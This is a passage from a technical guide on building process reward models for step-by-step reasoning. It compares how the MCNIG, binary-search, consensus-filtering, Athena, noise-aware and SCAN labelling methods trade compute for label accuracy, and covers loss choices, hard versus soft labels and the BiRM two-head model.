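It then compares the most likely right answer with the most likely wrong one:

NetInfo_i = max over right answers I_i(y) − max over wrong answers I_i(y)

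The score for a step is NetInfo_i − NetInfo_0, the change in net information from the bare problem. The step gets a 1 if its score is above a threshold. Suppose that, given only the pens problem, the model assigns log-probabilities of −3 to the right answer, 27, and −4 to the wrong answer, 23. The net information is 1. After the faulty subtraction, the log-probabilities might be −5 and −1, so the net information is −4 and the score is −5. The step would get a 0.

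The number of tokens the model processes is approximately

|q| + n · s + (n + 1) · S · T

where |q| is the length of the problem, S the number of sampled answers and T their average length. For the ten-step solution, with a 100-token problem and 30 answers of five tokens each, this gives 2,250 tokens. Labelling every step with rollouts takes 18,000, and the paper's formula for OmegaPRM's binary search gives about 6,600. Scoring existing text is also faster than generating the same number of tokens.

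The formula leaves out the tokens used to sample the 30 answers. The method labels up to eight of the sampled solutions, which any method would need to sample, but the other 22 are extra. At 500 tokens each, they add 1,375 tokens per labelled solution, bringing the total to about 3,600. That is still only a fifth of the tokens needed to test every step, but more than half of those needed for binary search. The paper reports a larger gap, with 110 million tokens for its method, compared with 820 million for OmegaPRM and 4.8 billion for Math-Shepherd's method.

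The saving depends on short answers. In a programming task, the answer is the whole program. Scoring 30 programs of 200 tokens each takes about 66,000 tokens per ten-step solution, more than making rollouts from every step. But comparing several answers helps most in programming. A simpler version, plain information gain, measures only how likely the reference answer becomes and needs no sampled answers. It did nearly as well on mathematics but much worse at labelling programming solutions, which can be right without matching the reference.

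Royer and colleagues labelled 1.49 million solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, database queries and medicine, and trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM. They also trained an ORM of the same size. The table shows how often each model chose a correct answer from several candidates.

| Benchmark | MCNIG labels | Plain information gain | ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.8% | 73.1% | 73.8% |
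| AIME (competition mathematics) | 32.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| BigCodeBench (Python) | 46.8% | 43.0% | 44.1% |
| BIRD (database queries) | 46.2% | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 57.7% | 49.0% | 62.0% |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 62.3% | 60.3% | 62.1% |

On average, the step labels gained only 0.2 percentage points over an ORM that needed none. The gain was larger on physics problems unlike anything in the training data, from 10.4% with the ORM to 14.7% with step labels.

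The results on ProcessBench are more encouraging. The MCNIG model had an F1 of 73.2, close to the 75.0 of a PRM from the Qwen team, while the released Math-Shepherd model had 41.1. But these PRMs differ in their base models and training problems. A fairer test would be to label the same solutions with rollouts and with MCNIG, then train the same base model on each set.

Like rollout labels, MCNIG labels depend on the final answer. Royer and colleagues chose the threshold by how well the step labels together predicted whether the final answer was right. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, from April 2026, also uses right and wrong answers, with rollout labels as a baseline.

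### Spending a fixed budget

Published figures for total compute are scarce and hard to compare. EpicPRM's dataset of 50,000 steps took about 260 hours on four A100s, or 1,040 GPU-hours. The AMCS dataset of about 200,000 solutions took about a week on four A800s, which are similar GPUs, or roughly 670 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, EpicPRM's labels would cost about $2,100, AMCS's $1,300, and Xu and colleagues' final-answer labels $17.

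The table compares the options under a budget of 100 million tokens, using the same ten-step solutions and eight rollouts per tested prefix. The figures include the 500 tokens for writing each solution and assume that the first error is equally likely to be at any step.

| Labelling method | Tokens per solution | Solutions labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 500 | 200,000 |
| MCNIG, 30 sampled answers | 4,100 | 24,000 |
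| Binary search (wrong answers only) | 7,100 | 14,000 |
| One step at a time until the first error | 13,700 | 7,300 |
| Rollouts from every step | 18,500 | 5,400 |

If the reward model will only choose among finished solutions, the developer should begin with final-answer labels on many solutions. Labels that take more compute are worthwhile only if a reward model trained on them outperforms an outcome reward model (ORM) trained on the same solutions, and the results from Xu and from Royer suggest that the gain may be small.

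To find mistakes, binary search is a better starting point, and the developer can use some of the rollouts it saves to check the result. If only one probe is wrong, the reported error is always directly next to it. In the 16-segment example, a false failure at segment 8 led to a reported error in segment 8, and a false success at segment 12 led to one in segment 13. Running eight more rollouts from each of the two prefixes around the reported error would therefore retest the doubtful result. This raises the total from 32 rollouts to 48, still far below 128. The developer should combine the old and new counts and look for a clear drop, because the hard-label rule becomes more lenient with extra rollouts.

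Guiding a search requires estimates of step values, and stopping at the first success would lose information needed for those estimates. For this purpose, it makes sense to start with about six rollouts per step and add more only where the results are mixed. It's also better to cover more problems than to estimate a few step values very precisely, unless a small difference between two steps would change what the search does.

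Before using the full token budget, the developer can use rollouts to label every step of 200 solutions and run the methods that use fewer tokens on the same solutions. That would take about 3.7 million tokens, under 4% of the budget in the table. If someone also marks the first error in each solution by hand, the developer can see which method finds the most errors per token on the problems the developer cares about.

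## Filtering and correcting the labels

More efficient labelling doesn't make the labels more accurate. When Ding and colleagues tested two common completers, rollouts misplaced the first error in more than half of the solutions. A developer can discard doubtful labels or change them. Discarding is simpler, but it wastes rollouts and may leave mostly easy examples. Changing labels keeps the data but requires other evidence about which labels are wrong.

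### Dropping problems that are too easy or too hard

The simplest filter removes whole problems before labelling begins. The OmegaPRM team attempted each MATH problem 32 times and kept only those with both correct and incorrect answers. According to *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, this was meant to reduce false negatives, which are common on very hard problems, and false positives, common on very easy ones.

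The 32 attempts per problem produced 384,000 solutions. A developer can label some of those solutions afterwards, so the filter adds little computation. But it removes only extreme cases. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, so the filter usually keeps it. If the success rate from its early steps is also about 5%, eight rollouts from a correct early step will all fail 66% of the time. The paper's experiments compare labelling methods and training objectives, but not filtered and unfiltered problems, so they don't show how much the filter helped.

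The noise study by Ding and colleagues supports a much higher minimum success rate, because labels were cleaner on problems that the completer usually solved. It gives less support for a maximum, since adding GSM8K problems to their MATH data still helped somewhat. However, the completer made so few mistakes on GSM8K that finding flawed solutions took more sampling.

A high minimum also removes the hardest problems from the training data, so the PRM has to score solutions to such problems without having been trained on any.

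### Keeping solutions where a judge agrees

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team had a general-purpose 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model check 860,000 solutions with rollout labels step by step. Their method, *consensus filtering*, keeps a solution only if the model and the rollouts agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the solutions survived, as did half of a larger set of three million.

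This filter can catch both kinds of wrong label. The judge may mark a wrong step as wrong even when the completer repairs it, or a correct step as correct even when the completer fails after it. In either case, the judge disagrees with the rollout label and the filter drops the whole solution. In the pens example, the earlier completer's hard labels put the first error at step 5. A competent judge would put it at step 4, so the filter would drop the solution, including its three correctly labelled good steps.

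A PRM trained on all 860,000 solutions with rollout labels had an average F1 of 40.1 on ProcessBench. Training on the judge's labels for the same solutions gave an F1 of 46.5, and training on only the 40% of solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed gave a similar score. A PRM trained on three million unfiltered rollout-labelled samples scored only 40.2. In best-of-8 selection, the differences between rollout-labelled, judge-labelled and filtered data were marginal.

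The team generated rollouts for every solution, then discarded most of the solutions. At the 18,500 tokens estimated earlier for a ten-step solution, keeping 40% takes about 46,000 tokens per solution kept, and a large judge must also check the whole dataset. Running the judge first would reduce the number of rollout tokens. If the judge finds an error at step 6, the developer can start the rollouts there and discard the solution as soon as one succeeds.

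The judge also makes mistakes, and its F1 on ProcessBench was 61.2. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part, it passed 90.9% of sound solutions but found the exact error in only 36.6% of flawed ones. If half of a set of Omni-MATH solutions were flawed and the rollouts labelled every solution correctly, only 29% of the solutions left after filtering would be flawed. On GSM8K, where the judge passes 96.9% of sound solutions and locates 62.8% of errors, the share would be 39%. The filter therefore removes flawed solutions more often than sound ones, especially when the errors are hard to see, and this bias is stronger on hard problems.

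Despite the bias, the 7-billion-parameter PRM that the team released, trained on 1.5 million filtered samples, had an F1 of 73.5, well above the judge's score. It must have learned something that the judge's verdicts alone don't contain, perhaps because the judge's mistakes are less consistent than its correct verdicts and the rollouts remove many of those mistakes.

Consensus filtering's need for a good critic is harder to avoid. Rollouts were appealing partly because they didn't need one. Rollouts also become less useful as judges improve. With a judge as good as o1-mini, whose F1 was 87.9, the rollouts would probably be wrong in many of the disagreements, and the filter would then discard solutions that the judge had labelled correctly.

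### Keeping steps where two completers agree

*Athena* replaces the judge with another completer. It labels every step twice, with a weak completer and a strong one, and keeps only the steps that get the same hard label from both. Weak and strong completers tend to make opposite errors, so they should rarely both be wrong about a step.

The paper tested this by comparing the labels with PRM800K's human labels on 50 problems. The last column below follows from the reported accuracies, because two binary labels that agree are either both right or both wrong.

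| Completers | Accuracy of each alone | Accuracy where they agree | Implied share of steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B (both weak) | 78.2%, 80.1% | 82.3% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B (both strong) | 83.4%, 84.7% | 85.6% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 72B | 78.2%, 83.4% | 94.1% | 70% |
| Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 72B | 80.1%, 83.4% | 95.2% | 70% |

If the errors of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 72B were independent, their labels would be 94.7% accurate where they agreed, which is almost exactly the accuracy the paper reports. For the two strong models, independent errors would give 96.5%, far above the actual 85.6%. Two strong completers therefore make mostly the same mistakes, so adding the second helps little. Using more than two completers brought no significant improvement in the paper's experiments.

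The filter discards about 30% of the steps, mainly correct steps that a weak model can't continue from and wrong steps that a strong model can repair. In the pens example, the weak and strong completers agree only on steps 2 and 3, which are both correct. The filter would remove every wrong label, but it would also discard the faulty subtraction, so the PRM would learn nothing about the mistake.

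Overall, filtering didn't leave too few bad steps. They made up 21% of the 5,000 filtered training samples and 19% of 300,000 unfiltered ones. But these shares don't measure how hard the remaining mistakes are to spot.

Filtering affected the trained PRM much less than it affected the labels. In best-of-8 selection on MathVista, a benchmark of 1,000 visual mathematics problems, a PRM trained on the filtered samples reached 74.1%, compared with 73.1% for one trained on 5,000 random samples. On WeMath, another visual benchmark, the scores were 45.8% and 45.2%. When both PRMs started from an outcome reward model, the gains were 1.2 and 0.8 points.

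The paper also reports that labelling the filtered set took about 45 times less computation, at 10 hours on eight GPUs compared with 20 days for the unfiltered set. But the filtered set is 60 times smaller, so each sample took about 25% longer to label. With the same training refinements, the PRMs trained on the two sets scored 75.2% and 75.5% on MathVista. Most of the reduction comes from needing few samples for this kind of test, and the results from the random set of 5,000 had already come close to showing that few are needed.

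The method may not work with newer completers. The team tried a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the strong completer. This model reasons at length and often checks its work, and with it more than 98% of the steps were labeled good. A filter that requires agreement would then keep almost no bad steps.

### Discounting rollouts that revise the step

A developer can correct a false positive instead of discarding it by finding the rollouts that caused it. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a judge reads each successful rollout and checks whether it explicitly revises or rejects the step in question. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The step's hard label becomes 0 if no successful rollouts remain.

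In the pens example, the only success after the faulty subtraction came from a rollout that redid it. That success no longer counts, so step 4 gets a 0 and the labels mark the first error at the right step.

This is easier for a judge than checking mathematics, because it only has to spot where the text revises an earlier step. The paper used a 7-billion-parameter general model as the judge. However, the judge could miss a rollout that continues with 81 instead of 71 without mentioning the change. The correction also cannot fix false negatives, since it can only change a label from 1 to 0.

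Judging the rollouts requires far more reading than consensus filtering, but it discards no solutions. The training set had 128,000 solutions with about a million steps, so eight rollouts from each step make about eight million rollouts. The judge has to read all the successful ones, while a consensus judge reads each solution once.

The paper's results suggest that the correction is not the high-precision filter the paper describes. The table compares the labels, before and after correction with the 7-billion-parameter judge, with human labels from PRM800K. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and F1, again assuming that F1 treats wrong steps as the positive class.

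| Completer | Label accuracy | Wrong steps labelled bad, as a share of all steps | Correct steps labelled good, as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math 7B, instruct | 66.5% → 69.3% | 34% → 41% | 32% → 28% |
| General 7B, instruct | 61.0% → 68.2% | 21% → 35% | 40% → 34% |
| General 32B, instruct | 63.1% → 66.7% | 22% → 35% | 41% → 31% |

With the 7-billion-parameter math model that generated the training set's rollouts, nearly four in ten of the labels the judge changed had been correct. The judge may mistake a double-check or a rewording for a revision, and a correct step with only one or two successful rollouts can easily lose them all. A 14-billion-parameter judge did better with this completer, and only about a quarter of the labels it changed had been correct.

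Even so, the corrected labels trained a better PRM. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3, and best-of-8 accuracy with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy rose from 71.5% to 74.7%. One solution in the paper contains a step with the false statement that 481 is prime (481 = 13 × 37). The PRM trained on uncorrected labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on corrected labels scored it 42.6.

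### Retraining on the model's own corrections

The same paper then uses the trained PRM to revise its own training labels. Let y be the current label of a step, r the PRM's score for it, and δ a threshold. The new label is

r if |r − y| > δ, and y otherwise

Suppose a correct step has a label of 0 because all eight rollouts failed. If similar steps elsewhere mostly have a label of 1, the PRM may give this one a score of 0.9. The difference exceeds the threshold, so 0.9 replaces the 0. The team trained a PRM on the revised labels and repeated the process, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This method needs no new rollouts and discards nothing, but each round requires scoring the whole dataset and training on it again.

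After three rounds, F1 had risen from 44.3 to 57.4. Best-of-8 accuracy improved less, from 74.7% to 75.9%, which is about the same as majority voting (75.8%). The starting point of 30.4 was low compared with the Qwen team's PRM, which reached 40.1 with uncorrected rollout labels on a larger dataset. The paper lists MATH-500, a test set, among its sources of training problems. This may have inflated the MATH scores but probably had less effect on the differences between the paper's own models.

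The method assumes that a label is more likely to be wrong when the PRM strongly disagrees with it. The paper justifies this on the grounds that little noise remains after the judge's correction, but in its own test of this completer and judge, 31% of the corrected labels were still wrong.

Retraining can work despite that much noise if the errors are inconsistent. A model trained on many similar steps learns their most common label and can then correct the exceptions.

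Disagreement between the PRM's predictions and the labels doesn't reveal a consistent labelling error, because the PRM learns the error too. If completers always repair a certain kind of mistake without comment, steps with that mistake always get a 1, and the PRM learns to score them as correct. The PRM can even spread the error to the few similar steps that were correctly labelled 0, because those labels now look like exceptions.

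The scores make it hard to tell what the retraining corrected. It was mainly meant to fix false negatives, which should have made the PRM less likely to reject sound solutions. On OlympiadBench, however, the PRM still passed about 61% of sound solutions, while the share of errors it located rose from 22.5% to 35.8%. On MATH, the share of sound solutions it passed rose from 78.5% to 79.8%, and the share of errors it located rose from 41.9% to 55.2%. Fewer false alarms before the real error could explain part of the gain in locating errors, but they should also have led the PRM to pass more sound solutions.

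The team compared the judge-corrected labels with human labels. The evidence for the self-revised labels is indirect because it comes from the scores of the PRMs trained on them. Checking a few hundred revised labels by hand would show how often the PRM had corrected a wrong label and how often it had made a correct one wrong.

### Softening labels near the first failure

SCAN, the method of Ding and colleagues, combines a problem filter with changes to the labels, and uses no judge. It has four stages:

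1. The completer writes 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems, which gives its success rate on each problem. The method keeps the problems with a high rate.
2. Solutions with right answers enter the training set with every step labelled correct, without rollouts.
3. For solutions with wrong answers, the completer makes eight rollouts from each step in order and stops at the first step where all eight fail.
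4. A formula turns the success rates into labels.

The team considered a tree search like OmegaPRM's but found it inefficient for large datasets. Each action depends on earlier results, so it is hard to run many in parallel, and storing the trees takes a lot of memory.

Let c_t be the soft label of step t, SC the completer's success rate on the bare problem, and T the first step from which all rollouts failed. The SCAN label is

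min(c_t / SC, 1) if T − t ≤ 2

and 1 for earlier steps, since each of those had at least one success. The formula addresses the team's finding that on problems the completer usually solves, rollouts tend to put the error slightly too late. The steps just before the first failure are therefore doubtful and get soft labels, while the rest keep their hard labels.

In the pens example, the first complete failure is at step 5. If the completer always solves the bare problem, SC = 1 and the labels are:

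| Step | Is it right? | Soft label | Hard label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | No | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 5 | Follows from the wrong 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The faulty subtraction now gets a label of 0.125 instead of 1. If the completer solved the problem only 80% of the time with no steps provided, the subtraction's label would be 0.125 / 0.8 ≈ 0.16, and step 3 would get min(0.875 / 0.8, 1) = 1. The division compensates for failures unrelated to the step. EpicPRM uses the same ratio but converts it to a label of 0 or 1.

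Ding and colleagues also want the division to make labels from different completers comparable. It does so only partly, because it corrects for how often a completer fails but not for how often it repairs mistakes. With the strong completer in the pens example, the faulty subtraction still has a ratio of 0.75, as it did under EpicPRM. At least one of that completer's rollouts succeeds from every step, so there is no step T to work back from, and the formula would label every step of the flawed solution correct.

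### What SCAN costs and gains

According to its abstract, SCAN uses 6% of the inference computation of ordinary rollout labelling. A completer with 1.5 billion parameters needs roughly a fifth of the computation per token of one with 7 billion. If three-quarters of its solutions have right answers and need no rollouts, labelling would take about 5% as much computation, which could explain the reported figure. Most of the saving would then come from using a small completer and skipping rollouts for solutions with right answers, not from cleaning the labels.

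SCAN's smaller dataset, with 101,000 samples, took 174 GPU-hours, and the full set of 197,000 took 375. The AMCS dataset, which was about the same size as the full set, took roughly 670, though on different hardware. SCAN uses every solution it labels with rollouts, while the Qwen team discarded more than half of theirs. But SCAN samples far more solutions than it keeps. If each of the four sampling runs for the smaller dataset covered all 7,500 problems, the completer generated 2.9 million solutions to get 101,000 samples.

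The main result is a rise in F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. This comparison overstates the effect of the cleaning, because 19.9 is the score of the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B model prompted to act as a judge, before any PRM training. The same model scored 28.9 after training on Math-Shepherd's data and 40.1 after training on the Qwen team's unfiltered rollout labels. These scores are closer to a fair baseline, although the problems and solutions in those two datasets differ from those in the cleaned one.

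The final score is slightly higher than the 56.5 of a PRM trained from the same model on PRM800K. The results for each part of the benchmark are less even:

| Part of ProcessBench | Errors located, SCAN | Sound solutions passed, SCAN | F1, SCAN | Errors located, PRM800K | Sound solutions passed, PRM800K | F1, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.9% | 90.7% | 80.9 | 53.1% | 95.3% | 68.2 |
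| MATH | 58.6% | 73.6% | 65.3 | 48.0% | 90.1% | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.2% | 47.8% | 45.9 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 37.8% | 53.1% | 44.2 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 44.3 |

SCAN's lead comes entirely from the two easier parts. On olympiad problems, its PRM rejects about half of the sound solutions. The selection of problems may be part of the reason. The training set contains only MATH problems that small completers usually solve, and the PRM may mark unfamiliar reasoning as wrong. The human labels also covered only MATH problems, but the PRM trained on them accepts sound solutions to harder problems much more often.

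In best-of-8 selection, the SCAN model averaged 70.1% with a Qwen policy and 57.2% with a Llama policy. The PRM800K model scored 69.3% and 56.3%, and majority voting scored 68.7% and 53.2%.

The team's ablations support each part of the label formula. Without cleaning, the PRM soon overfitted to the wrong labels. Softening the labels near the first failure and dividing by the success rate each improved both ProcessBench and best-of-8 results. A tolerance of two steps worked better than hard labels throughout or soft labels throughout. With the training set fixed at 30,000 samples, estimating the success rate from 128 solutions instead of 64 also helped.

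On solutions from ProcessBench, which have human labels, SCAN reduced the share of noisy samples from 56.2% to 19.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama completer, but only from 51.8% to 29.4% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One likely reason is that the Qwen model's false positives were concentrated on problems with a high success rate, which SCAN keeps.

### Combining SCAN with a judge

SCAN and consensus filtering seem to remove partly different errors. Ding and colleagues used the reasoning model QwQ-32B as a judge to filter ordinary rollout labels and SCAN labels, with 100,000 samples in each case. The PRM trained on the filtered SCAN labels had an F1 of 60.8 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 52.5 and 69.0% for the PRM trained on the filtered ordinary labels.

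Keeping only the ordinary labels that agreed with a judge therefore didn't remove all the harmful noise. SCAN scored 56.8 without a judge on a dataset of about the same size, and adding the judge raised its score by another four points. In this test, a developer who could use only one of the two methods would have done better with SCAN.

The combination still has trouble with errors that don't affect the answer. The solution to a³ + b³ + c³ = (abc)² includes an unsupported claim that there are no other triples, but its answer is right, so SCAN would label all its steps correct without any rollouts. Weak and strong completers would both succeed after the claim without needing to revise it. A judge might notice the missing argument, but consensus filtering would then discard the solution instead of labelling the claim as wrong, so the PRM would never be trained on it as an example of bad reasoning.

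## Training the reward model and scoring whole solutions

Once the labels are final, the developer trains a language model to predict them. Most groups do this in nearly the same way, but they disagree about whether hard or soft labels work better and how to turn step scores into one score for a solution.

### Turning a language model into a step scorer

The developer modifies the output of a language model that can already do mathematics. One option is to replace the layer that predicts the next token with a *score head*, a small network that outputs a single number. Zhang and colleagues put a head with two linear layers on Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. In April 2026, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* used a similar head on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with training settings close to Math-Shepherd's, so the method has changed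 little since 2023.

The other option keeps the language model as it is and uses its next-token probabilities as scores. Math-Shepherd's two special tokens work this way. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* adds a marker after every step, trains the model to predict "Yes" or "No" there, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Like Math-Shepherd, *Athena* uses hard labels for convenience, because soft labels need a loss that accepts a target such as 0.375 instead of a single correct token.

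In both designs, the score for a step comes from the token that ends the step. The language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at that token depends only on the problem and the steps so far, and a single pass can score every step. Only these step-ending tokens contribute to the loss.

Wang and colleagues found that a large reward model helped a small policy considerably, but a small reward model choosing among a large policy's solutions did worse than majority voting. As the number of candidates increased, their 70-billion-parameter reward models became more accurate and their 7-billion-parameter ones less accurate. They also tried three classes (good, neutral and bad) instead of two and saw little difference.

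### The loss

Let r_t be the model's score for step t and y_t the label. The usual loss is the single-step cross-entropy from earlier, summed over the labelled steps:

L = −Σ_t [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]

With a hard label, only one term of the loss remains, −log r_t for a good step or −log(1 − r_t) for a bad one. With a soft label, both terms remain, weighted by the shares of rollouts that succeeded and failed, respectively. According to *FreePRM* (2025), most existing work trains PRMs as classifiers with this loss.

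In the pens example, one of eight rollouts succeeded after the faulty subtraction. Suppose the PRM rightly scores that step 0.1. The loss is 0.38 with the soft label of 0.125, almost the lowest possible for that label, and 2.30 with the hard label of 1. The gradient with respect to the raw output (before a sigmoid function maps it to a number between 0 and 1) is r_t − y_t, which is −0.025 for the soft label and −0.9 for the hard label. Training on the soft label therefore hardly changes the score, while training on the hard label pushes it up almost as strongly as possible.

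Ma and colleagues prefer soft labels partly because, they argue, uncertain labels (those near 0.5) produce weaker gradients. This is true only if the model's own score is also near 0.5. If the model scores a step 0.9, the gradient is 0.4 for a label of 0.5 and −0.1 for a label of 1, so the uncertain label's gradient is four times as large in magnitude.

Some groups use the squared error (r_t − y_t)² instead. If the score comes from a sigmoid, this loss corrects confident mistakes more slowly. For a bad step that the model scores 0.99, the gradient with respect to the logit is 0.99 with cross-entropy and 0.02 with squared error. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones, so their comparisons don't separate the effect of the label type from the effect of the loss.

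They also removed the steps after the first error, and there is a mathematical reason for doing so. Suppose r_t is the probability that step t is correct, given that the earlier steps are. The probability that the first error is at step j is then

r_1 · r_2 · … · r_{j−1} · (1 − r_j)

The negative logarithm of this expression equals the hard-label cross-entropy over steps 1 to j, leaving out later steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes ordinary PRM training as maximising the model's probability for the true position of the first wrong step.

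### Comparing pairs of steps

OmegaPRM's tree often contains several next steps from the same prefix, which allows a *pairwise* loss. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* derives the target from a simple contest. Let the success rates after two alternative steps X and Y be p and q, and imagine one rollout from each. X wins if only its rollout succeeds, Y wins if only its own does, and a tie counts half for each. The probability that X wins is

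p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½(1 + p − q)

After step 3 of the pens solution, all eight rollouts from "96 − 15 = 81" might succeed, but only one of eight from "96 − 15 = 71". The target preference for the correct line is then ½(1 + 1 − 0.125) = 0.94. Training fits the reward model's preferences to such targets using the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model for learning from comparisons, in which the preference depends on the difference between the two lines' scores.

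The paper uses this formula only when both steps have at least one success. If one of them has none, it treats the preference as straightforward, which presumably means a target of 1. A step with one success in eight would then have a target of 1 against a step with none, while a step with two would have a target of only 0.56 against a step with one.

The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores, so it stays the same if the same amount is added to the scores of all the steps that continue a given prefix. A pairwise model can therefore rank alternative steps well without having a natural cut-off between good and bad ones, which puts it at a disadvantage on tests that require classifying each step as good or bad.

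### Hard labels against soft labels

Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference between label types in Math-Shepherd. The other direct comparisons disagree:

| Training labels | Test | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaPRM | Share of steps classified correctly | 63.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen team, unfiltered | Best-of-8 accuracy, average of seven benchmarks | 65.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen team, unfiltered | ProcessBench F1 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
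| Multimodal, InternVL2.5-8B as base model | VisualProcessBench F1 | 65.1 | 61.5 |
| Multimodal, Qwen2.5-VL-7B as base model | VisualProcessBench F1 | 65.6 | 62.2 |

VisualProcessBench is a set of visual reasoning problems with steps labeled by humans, and its F1 is calculated over steps. OmegaPRM's pairwise model, which is not in the table, classified 64.2% of steps correctly.

The OmegaPRM result is the only large result in favour of soft labels, and it is hard to interpret. The team built what it calls a small test set from MATH test problems, but the paper doesn't report how many steps the set contained or who or what labelled them. If the set had 200 steps, each accuracy would have a standard error of over three percentage points.

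If the test labels also came from rollouts, the experiment measured how well each model predicts rollout outcomes, not how well it finds mistakes. That could easily favour soft labels, for example if a test step counted as correct when most of its rollouts succeeded. If a single success was enough, the test labels would instead match the hard-label model's training target. A developer who doesn't know where the test labels came from shouldn't rely on this result to choose soft labels.

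After consensus filtering, Zhang and colleagues' hard-label PRMs clearly outperformed their soft-label ones in both kinds of test. Filtering should help hard labels more, because agreement with the judge makes the hard labels before the first error likely to be right but doesn't change the success rates used as soft labels. If three of eight rollouts from a correct step succeed, the step now has a verified hard label of 1, but its soft label is still 0.375.

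The multimodal comparison is the most informative about label type. It uses human test labels, a public training set of 565,000 solutions with 16 rollouts per step, and apparently cross-entropy loss throughout. Hard labels scored more than three points higher than soft labels with both base models. The paper's explanation is that soft labels are coarse, noisy estimates and that the model learns to fit the sampling noise. More sampling would reduce the noise, but correct steps in hard problems would still get low soft labels.

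For finding mistakes, the evidence favours hard labels, especially after cleaning. It is less informative about predicting success, for which a soft label is the more natural target.

### Steps with only a few successes

In the multimodal study, requiring three successful rollouts instead of one to label a step good lowered the PRMs' F1 from 65.1 to 63.0 with InternVL and from 65.6 to 62.7 with Qwen. Zhang and colleagues had also found, with eight rollouts, that raising the cut-off made PRMs worse.

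Yet the same study argues that good labels based on very few successes are harmful because they behave like flipped labels. Its theory flips each true label with probability η and asks how large the training updates are on average. For a well-trained model, the mean squared update from a step is proportional to

(1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η

where q is the probability of a good label under an ideal model. The paper treats the term with q as useful signal and the η at the end as noise. For q = 0.9, the signal is 0.09 when no labels are flipped. If a fifth of them are, the signal shrinks to 0.018 and the noise is 0.2.

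These findings are compatible, because a higher cut-off corrects the labels of mistakes that the rollouts later repair, but it also wrongly labels correct steps in hard problems as 0. A developer can avoid both errors by leaving such solutions out instead of relabelling them.

The study does this with a *balanced-information score* for each solution:

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) · R

Here p is the share of steps with a hard label of 1, and R is the average success rate of those steps. Solutions score high when they mix good and bad steps and their good steps usually lead to the right answer. The pens solution has p = 0.8 and R = 0.75, which gives 0.16. A flawless solution in which every rollout succeeds gets only 0.05. So does a solution with the same mix of labels as the pens solution but whose good steps lead to the right answer a quarter of the time.

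With InternVL, training on the top-scoring 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset and 62.9 for a random 10%. The Qwen model needed 25% of the data to match its full-data score.

The mix of labels seems to matter more than the doubtful positives. Only 3.6% of steps in the full dataset are labeled 0, so a random sample contains few examples of mistakes. Training InternVL on the quarter of solutions with the lowest success rates, which should contain many doubtful positives, gave an F1 of 64.2, compared with 63.4 for a random quarter. This is presumably because 12.6% of the steps in the low-success quarter were labeled 0. The quarter with the highest R gave the lowest F1, 62.8.

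### Scoring the past and the future separately

A developer can also train one model to predict both correctness and value. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built such a model, BiRM, with two score heads on a shared language model. The reward head estimates whether each step is correct, and the value head estimates whether the solution will reach the right answer. The combined score for a partial solution is

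f(s_t) = g(s_t) + β · h(s_t)

where g summarises the correctness scores up to step t, h is the estimated chance of success, and β sets the weight of h. The idea comes from A*, a route-finding algorithm that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left.

The two heads' scores can differ in useful ways. The true but unhelpful line about cos 208° should get a high correctness score and a lower value, while the unsupported claim that no other triples exist should get a low correctness score and a high value.

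Chen and colleagues trained the heads on 225,000 solutions, using the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge correctness. The value labels came from eight rollouts per step. Both heads were trained with a squared-error loss. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as both the policy and the reward models.

| Method | Best of 128 | Best of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3% | 57.6% |
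| ORM | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| PRM for correctness | 60.3% | 58.4% |
| Rollout-labelled PRM (Math-Shepherd method) | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| BiRM | 62.4% | 63.4% |

The correctness PRM got worse as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well. BiRM kept improving. In beam search with 100 samples, it reached 62.5%, compared with 60.7% for the PRM and 60.1% for the ORM.

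Part of BiRM's advantage over the rollout-labelled PRM may come from the judge's labels, which that PRM wasn't trained on. Adding two imperfect scores may also help, since their errors partly cancel. When Chen and colleagues applied the same formula to existing open ORMs and PRMs, without training a joint model, accuracy in choosing among 256 candidates was 57.8%, compared with 56.6% for the PRM alone and 51.4% for the ORM. A developer who already has both kinds of model can try adding their scores before training a new one.

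### Copying the final outcome onto every step

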